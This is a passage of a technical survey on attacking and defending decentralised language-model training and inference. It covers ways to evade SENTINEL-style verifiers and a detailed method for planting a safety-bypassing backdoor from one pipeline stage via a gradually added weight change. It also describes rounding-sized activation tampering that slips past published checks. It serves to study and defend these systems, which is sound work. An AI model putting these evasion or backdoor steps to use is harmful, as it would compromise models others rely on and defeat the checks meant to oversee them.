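Each flagged message adds one to the machine's violation count, and five violations lead to a permanent ban. A deviation 100 times the threshold leads to an immediate ban. The count falls by one after 100 consecutive clean steps, so an honest machine can recover from an occasional false alarm. The same rule lets an attacker avoid a ban by behaving for 100 steps after each tampered message. The attacker would gain little from messages that the verifier flags every time, but it could keep trying new kinds of tampering.

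However, if more than half the remaining machines in a stage look abnormal at the same step, the verifier treats this as a shift in training itself, clears the flags and continues.

### Results on 128 machines

The main experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch. Each of its 16 layers was a separate stage with eight replicas, giving 128 simulated workers on a few servers. Two of the eight replicas in each attacked stage were malicious, and the attackers started a quarter at a time. All replicas of the first layer and the last two layers were honest. Training lasted 5,000 steps, with no attacks or checks for the first 1,000.

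The table shows the final loss on C4, a collection of web text. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82, or a perplexity of about 46.

| Target | Attack | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations | Random values | 7.78 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Activations | All signs flipped | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Activations | 1% of signs flipped | 4.67 | 3.83 | 100% |
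| Activations | 100-step delay | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations | Added noise | 3.89 | 3.83 | 92% |
| Activations | Invisible noise (99%) | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients | Zeros | 3.94 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients | Random values | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients | All signs flipped | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Gradients | 1% of signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |
| Gradients | 10% of signs flipped | 3.99 | 3.98 | 0% |
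| Gradients | 30% of signs flipped | 3.93 | 3.94 | 0% |
| Gradients | 100-step delay | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients | Added noise | 10.81 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients | Invisible noise (99%) | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |

A model guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.76. So a minority of machines sending zeros as activations was enough to destroy the model, while zeros sent as gradients did little harm. The random gradients in Snewin's example would have been disastrous, but the verifiers banned those machines after one step.

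Most of the attacks on activations led to a ban within about seven steps. Catching machines that sent invisible noise in the gradients took between 100 and 230 steps on average, and the verifiers never caught about a fifth of them. The loss stayed well above normal in those runs.

Flipping every activation's sign did much less damage here than in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The loss of 4.11 corresponds to a perplexity of 61, far below the thousands they reported. Replicas probably explain much of the difference, because most batches did not pass through an attacker and averaging the gradients diluted the effect of those that did. The experiments also differed in other ways, including whether the model was trained from scratch or fine-tuned.

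### Attacks the verifiers missed

On C4, the verifiers caught none of the machines that flipped the signs of gradients. The final loss was between 3.89 and 3.99 with the checks on, the same as with them off apart from small random differences. The results on FineWeb, another collection of web text, were almost identical. On OpenWebText, the verifiers caught 17% of the attackers in one version of the attack, after about 1,500 steps on average, and 4% or none in the others.

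The likely reason is that the gradient at a given position often changes sign from one piece of text to the next, so its running average is close to zero. Flipping a gradient's sign therefore barely changes its distance from the average, and honest gradients already disagree with the average's sign about half the time. Activations have more consistent patterns, which a sign flip disrupts.

In Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, an attack that escaped detection raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which increases perplexity by nearly a fifth. They conclude that such attacks have only a limited effect on training, which is true compared with a loss of 10. But the increase is larger than the difference of about 0.10 between their undisturbed 0.6-billion-parameter and 1.2-billion-parameter models, although the two runs used slightly different settings. A saboteur could therefore cancel more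 than the benefit of doubling the model's size without being banned.

The verifiers also often missed added noise in the larger experiments. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, with 64 workers and three malicious replicas out of eight, they caught none of the machines that added noise to their activations. This attack did little harm, with a loss of 3.74 compared with 3.72 without an attack. They also missed all the machines that added noise to gradients, and the loss reached 3.81. In a run of the smaller model with 256 workers, they caught only 26% of the machines adding noise to activations. The final loss was 3.98, compared with 3.89 to 3.95 under the other attacks in that setting.

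The verifiers also flagged honest machines more often in some tests. When attackers on the 1.2-billion-parameter model sent outdated activations, the verifiers caught every attacker, but only 37.5% of the machines they flagged were malicious. In one FineWeb test on the smaller model, the figure was 51%. The loss stayed close to normal in both cases, but it doesn't reflect the serious harm to volunteers or paid participants who are permanently banned for honest work. Dolatabadi and colleagues did little tuning for the larger settings and expect that more would help.

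### Mixed attacks and larger models

In a real network, attackers could use different methods at the same time. When three of the eight replicas in each stage were malicious and each used a randomly chosen method, the verifiers caught 92% of them on C4, and training ended with a loss of 3.83, close to the 3.82 reached without attacks. About one in six of the machines flagged was honest.

The largest test used a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, with a mix of attacks on activations only. The verifiers caught 69% of the attackers, and 95% of the machines they flagged were malicious, for an F1 score of 80%. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 for an undisturbed run. This is good evidence that the checks can keep a bigger model from collapsing, but the run covered only about 500 million tokens, a thousandth of what Pluralis and its contributors used to train their 8-billion-parameter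 model.

In longer runs of 30,000 steps, half the replicas in each stage were malicious, but they began attacking one at a time. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had a loss of 3.36 on C4, compared with 3.35 without attacks. For a smaller GPT-style model, the loss was 3.75 instead of 3.65, so the attacks still did some damage.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested SENTINEL in a more realistic network, based on SWARM, with 128 separate cloud machines that could disappear during training. They gave the verifiers' job to 32 trainers, the machines that relay batches between stages. Each trainer kept its own running averages but shared violation counts through a common database. In a mixture of activation and gradient attacks, the trainers caught two thirds of the attackers and flagged no honest machines. Training continued normally, whereas it broke down without the checks. The test lasted only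 2,500 steps.

Random routing lets an undetected attacker affect more trainers. In a fixed grid, the attacker affects the batches of one pipeline, but in SWARM any trainer may send it a batch, so its false messages can gradually distort every trainer's average. The trainers might then flag all the honest machines in that stage, which is why Dolatabadi and colleagues stress careful calibration.

### Coordinated and informed attackers

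Attackers who act together pull the average towards their own messages. With three malicious replicas out of eight, the checks remained effective as long as no more than 60% of the attackers acted at once. Above that, false alarms rose sharply. The tested tolerance is therefore less than a quarter of the machines in a stage (60% of three eighths), well short of one half.

In another test, the attackers knew how the defence worked. Each kept its own running average with the same β as the verifier, then sent an old version of that average, shifted in a chosen direction and with some noise added. This was meant to look normal while steadily skewing the model's training. Without checks, the attack raised the loss to 7.78, whether it targeted activations or gradients. With checks, the verifiers caught all the attackers, and the loss stayed at 3.84 or below. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that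 each attacker sees only part of the traffic, so its average differs from the verifier's.

This result is encouraging, but the attack is a fairly weak version of an informed attack. A message built from an average lacks the variation that real text produces, and the verifier checks for that kind of abnormality. A stronger attacker would compute the correct output and then search for the most harmful change that stays within all four limits. They could also flip the signs of gradients, which already works. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not generalise to every strategy.

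### The convergence theorem

Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much harm small, undetected changes can do. Suppose a fraction γ of the machines in a stage are malicious, each can change its message by at most ε, and later stages amplify a change by at most a factor G. The error in that stage's averaged weight gradient is then at most

ζ = γ G ε

Training with this error still makes progress. Over T steps, the average squared size of the true gradient is at most

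A/T + B ζ² + C σ²

Here σ² is the noise from training on random samples, and A, B and C depend on the starting loss and on settings such as the learning rate. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the other two remain, so training approaches a region where the loss is nearly flat. This region is larger if attackers can make larger changes. Without attackers or momentum, the bound reduces to a standard result for gradient descent.

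The theorem shows where a pipeline is vulnerable. G is the product of the amplification in all later stages, so it is typically largest near the start of the model. If ten later stages each doubled a deviation, G would include a factor of 1,024. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for early stages but leave this to future work.

The link between the theorem and the checks is weaker than it appears. Dolatabadi and colleagues take the largest undetected change to be

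ε = τ / (L(1 + γ))

where τ is the threshold and L is the most that the distance measure can change per unit of change in the message. Their proof establishes that any change smaller than this can escape detection. It does not establish that the verifier will catch every larger one. Suppose the running average is 0, the correct gradient is 1, and the attacker sends −1. The message has changed by 2, but its absolute distance from the average is still 1, so no threshold on that distance can catch it, however strict. The undetected sign flips in the experiments fit this pattern. The theorem therefore limits the damage if the changes are small, but the checks do not guarantee that they are.

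The theorem's conditions also differ from those of the system that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested. The theorem assumes a fixed threshold, while the system's threshold adapts. It covers gradient descent with momentum, but the experiments used AdamW. It also requires distance measures that change smoothly, but the share of differing signs jumps when a number crosses zero.

Even where the theorem applies, reaching a nearly flat region of the loss doesn't guarantee a good or safe model. A backdoor can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged, and *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) reports planting one from a single intermediate stage.

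The theorem also does not cover attacks on the averaging between replicas. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and Bulyan, two rules that protect this step, and the loss rose only slightly, to 3.87 and 3.88. The attackers in that test still tampered with the messages between stages, not the averaging, so the test shows that the defences can run together but not that they stop both kinds of attack.

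### What the verifiers need

SENTINEL depends on trusted verifiers that can see all the traffic between stages. Their computing cost is small: Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate $0.15 an hour for a trainer that also acts as a verifier, compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker in a 4-billion-parameter run. The difficulty is where to put them. The trainers in Agora's May 2026 run could have served as verifiers, but according to *Agora*, the run guarded against malicious behaviour by checking the software package when a machine joined.

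Agora no longer uses these relays. Its one central service, which Pluralis runs on its own machines, stores coordination records and "touches no batch". Each receiving machine could instead compare the messages it gets from different replicas, much as each trainer did in the SWARM test. But strangers own those machines too, and a malicious one could accuse honest neighbours or ignore an accomplice. Sending copies of the traffic to a trusted verifier would avoid this but use more bandwidth.

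The machines also need to be honest while the running averages are first built up. In the experiments, checks that began too early flagged many honest machines, and the results became reliable only after about 1,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider this initial honest period practical because an organiser can begin with its own machines. In their example, it trains a 40-stage model on 40 of its own machines, then admits 280 public ones as seven more replicas of each stage. The organiser would still own an eighth of the machines and have one trusted machine in every stage.

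After that, honest machines must outnumber malicious ones in each stage, which random assignment can make likely if attackers are few enough. Attackers who hold the majority can distort the average and also escape detection. If they send abnormal messages at the same step, they trigger the rule for natural shifts, and the verifier clears all their flags. The requirement is especially strict when a stage has few replicas. With two, for example, both must be honest. Pluralis illustrates its current architecture with two replicas per stage, although the number varies in practice.

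SENTINEL's design also assumes that honest replicas hold the same weights. Agora's replicas synchronise only gradually, so their outputs can drift apart even when all of them are honest. Wider thresholds would tolerate this drift but would also let attackers make larger changes undetected. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave adapting SENTINEL to this kind of training for future work.

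## Planting a backdoor or altering answers from a single stage

An attacker who sends zeros or random numbers ruins the model for everyone, and the organiser sees the loss rise. A subtler attacker wants the model to misbehave only on selected prompts and otherwise work normally, so that people keep using it. The owner of a single middle stage can plant this kind of backdoor during fine-tuning without reading any of the training text. Once the model is in use, the owner of a stage can also change individual answers.

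### Why the loss can miss a backdoor

Organisers usually monitor training through the validation loss, the average error on text held back from training. The attacker chooses the backdoor's trigger, so this text probably doesn't contain it. Even if one of 10,000 equally long validation prompts did contain it, and the backdoor added 5 to the loss on that prompt, the average would rise by only 0.0005, which nobody would notice.

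The usual way to plant a backdoor is to add training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. A middle stage can't do this because it handles only vectors. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes the same obstacle for a server in split learning, which can't insert triggers into the client's raw inputs because it has no access to them. In earlier attacks on split learning, the server got around this by training a "parrot" model and replacing some of the client's activations with the parrot's. In *IBAS* (2025), the altered activations change the gradients that go back to the client, so the client's own layers learn the backdoor.

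### A weight change prepared in advance

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) instead changed the weights of the attacker's own stage. Their attack targets the fine-tuning of a public model, and the attacker does most of the work before fine-tuning begins.

The attacker downloads the complete base model, so at home it can use ordinary text. It freezes every stage except the one it will run in the pipeline, then trains that stage on public examples of dangerous requests. The examples teach the model to comply when the trigger is present and to respond safely when it is absent. Subtracting the stage's original weights from the new ones gives the weight change that produces the backdoor:

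Δ = θ_backdoored − θ_base

During the real fine-tuning, the attacker does its assigned work but occasionally adds a small fraction of Δ to its weights, until it has added all of Δ. Suppose one weight is 2.00 in the base model and 2.50 in the backdoored copy, so its entry in Δ is 0.50. If honest fine-tuning would move the weight to 2.10, ten additions of 0.05 bring it to about 2.60. The result is approximate because the additions affect later training updates.

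Researchers call this way of combining models task arithmetic. Ersoy and colleagues preferred it to averaging the two models' weights, which can badly damage what a model learns from fine-tuning. Preparing Δ from the same base model also reduces interference.

In this attack, the neighbouring stages receive correctly computed activations and gradients, rather than the sign flips and random gradients of earlier experiments. After each addition, the attacker's machine computes these from its altered weights, and the other stages continue training around the altered block.

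### Results on a four-stage pipeline

Ersoy and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on conversations about finance for 750 steps. They split its 16 layers into four equal stages and gave the attacker the second. To measure the backdoor, they sent the finished model dangerous requests and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

With the trigger in the prompt, only 6% of the backdoored model's answers were safe, compared with 80% after fine-tuning without an attack. Ordinary fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards, so a fifth of its answers were unsafe even without the attack. The attack therefore accounts for a drop of 74 percentage points in the share of safe answers, although it is usually summarized as succeeding 94% of the time. When the trigger was absent, the model behaved much as it would have without the attack,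 according to *Backdoor in the Middle*, an account of the work by Gensyn, where Ersoy and Blagoev are based. The validation loss also stayed close to that of the clean run.

Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model for another 500 steps on safe answers to dangerous requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of these requests. Gensyn comments that a backdoor can be difficult to erase without knowing the trigger. The safety training used only a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so stronger training might have removed more of the backdoor.

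When an attacker added all of Δ at the start, the validation loss spiked, which would have alerted the organiser, and the later safety training erased the backdoor. Gradual addition therefore seems to make a backdoor harder to notice and remove. The comparison doesn't show why the gradual backdoor lasts longer, because the two attacks differed in timing as well as in the size of each addition. The sudden change could fade over all 750 steps of fine-tuning, while the gradual one was complete only after about a third of them.

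Other backdoors also vary in how well they survive later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied attackers who poison the data in successive phases of training. Clean training on human preferences largely suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, but one planted during the preference training survived the reinforcement learning that followed. These attackers changed data rather than weights, but the results are a reason to doubt that 60% is a typical survival rate.

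The evidence for the one-stage attack comes from one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and one attacker position. Ersoy and colleagues say in their abstract that the attack works independently of the dataset, but testing on a single dataset can't establish that. They left LoRA and similar methods to future work.

The attacker must know the base model and which of the model's layers it will hold. Knowing the base model is realistic for fine-tuning, since the network can hardly hide a public model from the people running it. An attacker who doesn't know its position can do extra work to prepare a separate Δ for every possible stage. The attack as described does not apply to runs that start from random weights, such as Agora's public training runs, because they have no base model from which to prepare Δ.

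### Honest replicas and statistical checks

The experiment used a single pipeline, so nobody else held a copy of the attacker's stage. No published test of the attack appears to include honest replicas of that stage, and Ersoy and colleagues leave countermeasures to future work.

Replicas should at least slow the attack. If eight replicas average their weights and one is malicious, an addition of 0.1Δ shrinks to 0.0125Δ, so the attacker needs 80 additions instead of 10. At the experiment's rate of one every 25 steps, these would take 2,000 steps, far more than the 750 in the run. Larger additions would save time but make the attacker's weights stand out from the other replicas', and a rule such as Krum might then exclude them. Several colluding replicas would reduce the dilution.

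*Ghost in the Cloud* reports that when many participants train complete copies of a language model together, a single malicious participant can seriously damage the model's safety training. Two defences stop simple versions of this attack, one by rejecting updates that do badly on ordinary tasks and the other by prompting each uploaded model and looking for harmful answers. In the system studied in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), participants exchange adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and screen the ones they receive with prompts based on their own data. These checks need a model that can answer prompts, and a block from the middle of a pipeline can't do that until somebody joins it to trusted copies of all the other stages.

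Statistical checks on the messages between stages are also untested against this backdoor. The benchmark by Dolatabadi and colleagues covers what they call "training-interruption attacks", and a backdoor is designed not to interrupt training. On text without the trigger, a backdoored stage may send activations that look ordinary. If the verifier accepts them, its running average also drifts towards the activations that the attacker's weights produce. Gensyn warns that such verification "may not provide any security", but this is a prediction, not a result. If the stage had honest replicas, the average would include their activations too, and the altered machine might differ enough to be flagged. Recomputing the stage's weight updates could also expose the additions directly.

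### Running a cheaper model

During inference the weights are fixed, so the owner of a stage can't spread damage to the other stages, but can still change every answer that passes through their machine. The simplest motive is money, because an owner who is paid a fee to run eight layers makes more profit by running only some of them.

*VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking networks of this kind, lists several shortcuts. A machine could leave out layers, store its weights at lower precision, cut the answer short or reuse old activations. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) measured how much computation some of these save on a model with 0.6 billion parameters:

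| Shortcut | Computation saved |
|---|---|
| Using a 0.5-billion-parameter model instead | 21% |
| Skipping every second layer | 38% |
| Replacing the weight matrices with simpler approximations | 43% |
| Letting attention look back only 16 tokens | 8–41% |

In these tests the cheater ran the whole model and answered six prompts. The owner of one stage would save computation only on its own block. It would also find it difficult to substitute an unrelated smaller model, because the next stage expects vectors in the original model's format, but skipping or compressing layers keeps that format.

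The figures show how much a cheat could save, but there seems to be little or no published evidence on how much worse the answers become when one stage in a pipeline takes the shortcut and the rest are honest. The damage could be small enough for users to miss, particularly with lower-precision weights.

A cheater may also take the shortcut only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers companies that sell access to a whole model but secretly use a cheaper one. Such a company can make statistical detection harder by sending only a fraction of requests to the substitute. It can also recognise likely test prompts and answer them with the real model. The owner of a middle stage could recognise them too, because although the stage receives no text, its owner can recover prompts from activations. The validator requests proposed in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning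 of Large Language Models Over The Internet* would therefore have to resemble ordinary users' requests in content as well as form.

### Errors small enough to pass as rounding

A malicious stage can also run the right layers and then alter the result. Qu and colleagues list this among the "utility threats" to shared inference, along with deliberate delays. Any check that compares activations has to tolerate normal rounding differences between GPUs, and an attacker can use that tolerance to make small but harmful alterations without being detected.

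Zamir (2026), in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, proved that small errors in individual layers can greatly change a network's output. For any network of a simple standard type, there is another that gives exactly the same outputs when every layer runs correctly. An attacker can move this second network's output to any value in a chosen range while keeping each layer's error within a tolerance δ.

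The second network has some extra numbers in each layer. In an honest run they are all zero and have no effect. Each middle layer multiplies them by g, and the last layer multiplies them by M and adds them to the output or subtracts them from it. If the network has k layers and the attacker changes one of the extra numbers from 0 to u after the first layer, the output moves by

M × g^(k−2) × u

Zamir gives the example of a 20-layer network with g = 2, M ≈ 0.15 and a tolerance of 0.001. An error of 0.001 grows to about 40 (0.15 × 2¹⁸ × 0.001). If the output scores lie between −20 and 20, that is enough to move a score from one end of the range to the other.

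This rules out a general guarantee that small errors in each layer add up to a small error in the answer. Zamir built the second network to have this weakness, so the result doesn't show that ordinary language models have it. Zamir is partly concerned that a model's supplier could build in the same weakness, and that tests of the model's normal behaviour wouldn't reveal it.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, found that ordinary models are vulnerable too. They split three open models of 27 to 31 billion parameters into five stages and made one stage malicious. As in Petals, the user's machine kept the embedding layer and the output head. The attacker aimed to make the model end its answer immediately.

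The malicious stage first computes its correct activations h for the prompt. It then uses the public weights of the later stages to search for a slightly different message ĥ that makes an immediate stop as likely as possible, subject to

‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖ ≤ ρ

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activations treated as one long vector. Shi and colleagues set ρ by running the same prompts on two types of GPU and measuring how far the honest results differed. For the first stage, ρ was between 0.38% and 0.88%, depending on the model. The attacker alters only the activations for the prompt, not those for later tokens.

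The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly with a malicious first stage. The random changes were the same size as the attacker's. Each figure comes from four attempts at each of 30 problems.

| Model | Task | No attack | Random change | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Mathematics | 98.3 | 99.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Programming | 84.2 | 79.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Following instructions | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
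| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Mathematics | 93.3 | 93.3 | 3.3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Programming | 95.0 | 92.5 | 0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Following instructions | 95.8 | 96.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mathematics | 92.5 | 93.3 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Programming | 70.8 | 75.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Following instructions | 85.0 | 85.0 | 10.0 |

Qwen stopped at the first token every time. Gemma was less predictable and sometimes repeated a word until it reached the length limit. In one case it produced fragments in several languages, wrote that there was a glitch, started again and gave the right answer. Random changes of the same size did almost nothing, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

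The attack worked from all five positions in the pipeline, and accuracy on the mathematics problems never exceeded 7%. Changes calculated on one type of GPU also worked on other types.

Shi and colleagues tried four published checks against the attack. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and check, the check never identified the attacker, although the test setup specified which stage to examine. Some checks accepted the altered activations. Others detected a problem only after later stages had amplified it, and then attributed it to an honest machine or to no machine.

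One of the four was SENTINEL, adapted from training to inference. It accepted 98% of Muse runs whether or not they were under attack, and rejected 88% of honest Qwen runs. This is a poor result, but Dolatabadi and colleagues designed the method for training, where the averages keep updating, whereas Shi and colleagues froze them.

The attack's search can take up to 800 steps for each prompt, and in most positions every step involves a forward and a backward pass through the rest of the model. The attacker therefore needs enough hardware to run the later stages itself, and the delay could look suspicious. An empty answer is obvious to the user, who can try again through other machines if the network has them. But if nobody identifies the attacker, its machine stays in the network and can block further requests.

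### Steering towards a chosen answer

A plausible but false answer could do more harm than an empty one. Researchers have known for some years that changing a model's activations can steer what it writes. In *Backdoor Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2023) took the difference between a model's activations for benign and malicious behaviour and added it during inference to weaken the model's safeguards. They did not design the attack for a pipeline of strangers' machines.

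ActivationBackdoor, a 2026 attack by Zichun Su and colleagues, targets shared inference. According to Shi and colleagues, a participant steers the activations only under certain conditions, which gives the effect of a backdoor while the attacker's machine is in use. The attack doesn't try to keep its changes small, and its evaluation tested whether the activations seemed statistically unusual, not whether a check of the computation would catch the changes.

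Shi and colleagues kept their changes within rounding error but tested only attacks that end an answer early. It is still an open question whether a stage can make a large model give a particular false answer within the same limits. Zamir proved that this is possible for specially built networks. In ordinary models, it may be harder than ending an answer early, because the attacker has to control a whole sequence of tokens instead of one.

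During inference, the owner of a stage could also serve altered weights, like those that Ersoy and colleagues prepared before fine-tuning. The owner could make the whole change at once, because there is no training loss for anyone to watch. Ersoy and colleagues measured the backdoor's success only in training, so its success during inference is unknown. Such a backdoor would disappear when another machine took over the stage, whereas one planted during training remains in every copy of the finished model.

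Some pipelines also let a stranger's machine run the output head. The machine's owner can then alter an answer without any of these methods, by returning different tokens. Petals prevents this by keeping the output head on the user's machine.

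## Checking a stage's work by recomputation and proof

Statistical checks such as SENTINEL test whether a message is typical of the stage that sent it. A typical message can still be wrong, as the undetected sign flips and the rounding-sized changes to activations show. A stricter test is whether the message is the correct result for that input, and the simplest way to find out is to recompute it.

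### Running every stage twice

Lu and colleagues give each machine a copy of the previous stage's layers as well as its own. For example, stage 3 sends stage 4 both its input, h_2, and its output, h_3. Stage 4 runs its copy of stage 3's layers on h_2 and compares the result with h_3 before running its own layers.

An attacker at stage 3 could get around this by making up an input, computing the correct output for it and sending both, since the pair would match. Lu and colleagues therefore add a "jumping connection", over which stage 2 also sends h_2 directly to stage 4. Stage 4 can then check that stage 3 used the right input.

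If stage 4 raises an alarm, stage 3 may have tampered with its output, or stage 4 may be malicious and falsely accusing stage 3. Stage 2 might also have sent different versions of h_2 to stages 3 and 4. To rule that out, Lu and colleagues route all messages through a trusted central server, which forwards the same h_2 to both. Either stage 3 or stage 4 could still be at fault, because the server only forwards messages and doesn't repeat the calculation.

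The server skips both stage 3 and stage 4 for that batch, without trying to work out which is at fault, and passes h_2 straight to stage 5. The model can still run because every layer takes and returns vectors of the same width. Stage 2's layers and stage 5's copy of stage 4 keep their weights unchanged for that step, so that originals and copies stay identical. Skipping avoids restarting the batch, but it lets a malicious stage exclude an honest neighbour at any time by raising a false alarm.

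Lu and colleagues tested this against their sign-flipping attack, applied in half the training iterations. Bloom-7B's perplexity on OpenWebText was 103 without an attack, 3,077 with the attack, and 53 with both the attack and the defence. The defended model also beat the undisturbed one in the other seven tests, which also suggests that the baseline was weak. In an earlier version of the work, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), Lu, Dai and colleagues explain that they had switched off dropout to keep the copies consistent. Dropout randomly ignores some numbers during training to prevent overfitting, and skipping stages may have had a similar effect.

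Lu and colleagues use a logical argument to claim that the scheme detects 100% of attacks, and did not test detection separately. The argument assumes a single attacker, trusted first and last stages, a trusted server and identical copies. Two neighbouring attackers could defeat the check. If stage 3 sends a false h_3 and stage 4 does not report it, stage 5 can confirm only that stage 4 computed correctly on the h_3 that stage 4 received.

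Every machine has to store and run two blocks of layers. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that full duplication would halve their network's throughput, from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483, though they calculated this slowdown rather than measuring it in a run.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

A verifier can save most of this cost by repeating only some steps, chosen at random. If it checks each step with probability q and a stage cheats on k steps, the probability of catching the stage at least once is

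1 − (1 − q)^k

| Steps with cheating | 1% checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the stage can't predict which steps the verifier will check and that a check never misses.

Checking 5% of steps is enough to catch a free-rider who cheats all the time, typically after about 20 steps, but it protects poorly against an attacker who needs only a few steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because some of their attacks damaged training within a few iterations. To catch a single bad step with 95% probability, the verifier would have to check 95% of all steps. The organiser could undo the damage by restoring weights saved before the attack, but only after discovering the attack.

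Spot checks suit inference better than training, because a missed cheat spoils one answer and not the model. They also deter cheating. If 5% of the work is checked, cheating loses money on average when the penalty is more than 19 times the gain from an undetected cheat. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes spot checks with penalties in a real decentralised run, where untrusted machines generated answers for training a reasoning model. Validators could check a random sample, paying for valid batches and penalising invalid ones. Penalties are less of a deterrent to a saboteur who is willing to lose a deposit or can return under a new name.

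### Why honest machines disagree

Checking a stage by recomputation is complicated because two honest machines often get results that differ in the last digits. Computers store most numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

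*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example, at realistic precision, of how the order of addition can change a result. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in that order using 32 bits, then rounding to 16 bits, gives 23.390625. If the 0.2 is added second, the result is 23.375.

A GPU divides each long sum among thousands of threads, and different models of GPU divide it differently, so their results differ slightly. These differences can grow through the layers. During text generation, one changed token affects every token after it.

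One response is to tolerate small differences. This works on any hardware, but it also allows changes like those Shi and colleagues used to make models stop answering.

The other response is to make the arithmetic reproducible. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library called RepOps that fixes the order of additions in every sum. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can still compute many entries at once while adding the terms of each in the fixed order. The table shows how much longer this takes than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

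| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning) |

The overhead was much larger on the T4, an older and smaller GPU, which is a problem for networks of volunteers' hardware. RepOps also supported only 32-bit numbers. Most language models run at 16 bits or fewer, so the overhead compared with normal practice would be even larger.

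Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order. The trainer computes at 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the resulting differences. But when a value is close to a rounding boundary, one GPU may round it up and another down, so the trainer logs which way it rounded such values and the checker rounds them the same way.

With this log, three types of GPU produced identical weights when fine-tuning the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log took up about 20 MB per training step, although the checker needed only about 20 of its entries. A dishonest trainer could choose its rounding directions to favour one outcome, but it could choose only among models that differ by a few roundings, so it could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way.

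### Finding the first differing operation

Exact reproducibility makes it possible to settle disputes with much less computation. If a client gives the same training job to two machines and gets different results, there must be a first operation at which they diverged, because both started from the same weights. A referee only has to find that operation and repeat it. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. The client can be the referee, even if it has little computing power.

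The search uses hashes, short codes computed from data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash, so the machines can compare gigabytes of weights by exchanging a few bytes.

1. During training, each machine saves its weights and the optimiser's stored values at regular intervals. In a dispute, it sends the referee a hash of each saved state.
2. The referee finds the first interval at whose end the hashes differ. Both machines rerun that interval and save their states more often. They repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
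3. For that step, each machine lists every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
4. If the machines disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle this from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee runs the operation itself.

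For a run of 8,000 steps with 20 intervals per round, the search narrows to 400 steps, then 20, then 1. The machines rerun 400 steps and then 20, just over 5% of the job. Saving the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model 20 times takes a few hundred gigabytes. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model.

The client gets the right result if at least one machine is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result, and if they all submit the same wrong result, there is no dispute. The main drawback is that at least two machines must do the whole computation. With the RepOps overhead for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on an A100, two machines together use about 3.3 times the computing of one ordinary run.

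Srivastava and colleagues avoid routinely duplicating the training. A client who suspects cheating asks an auditor to repeat it, and a similar search then locates the disputed step. The trainer must give the auditor the data, the settings and the rounding log, and the auditor needs enough hardware to repeat the run. The method can prove that someone cheated, but it doesn't stop the client from using the bad model in the meantime.

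### Fingerprints of activations

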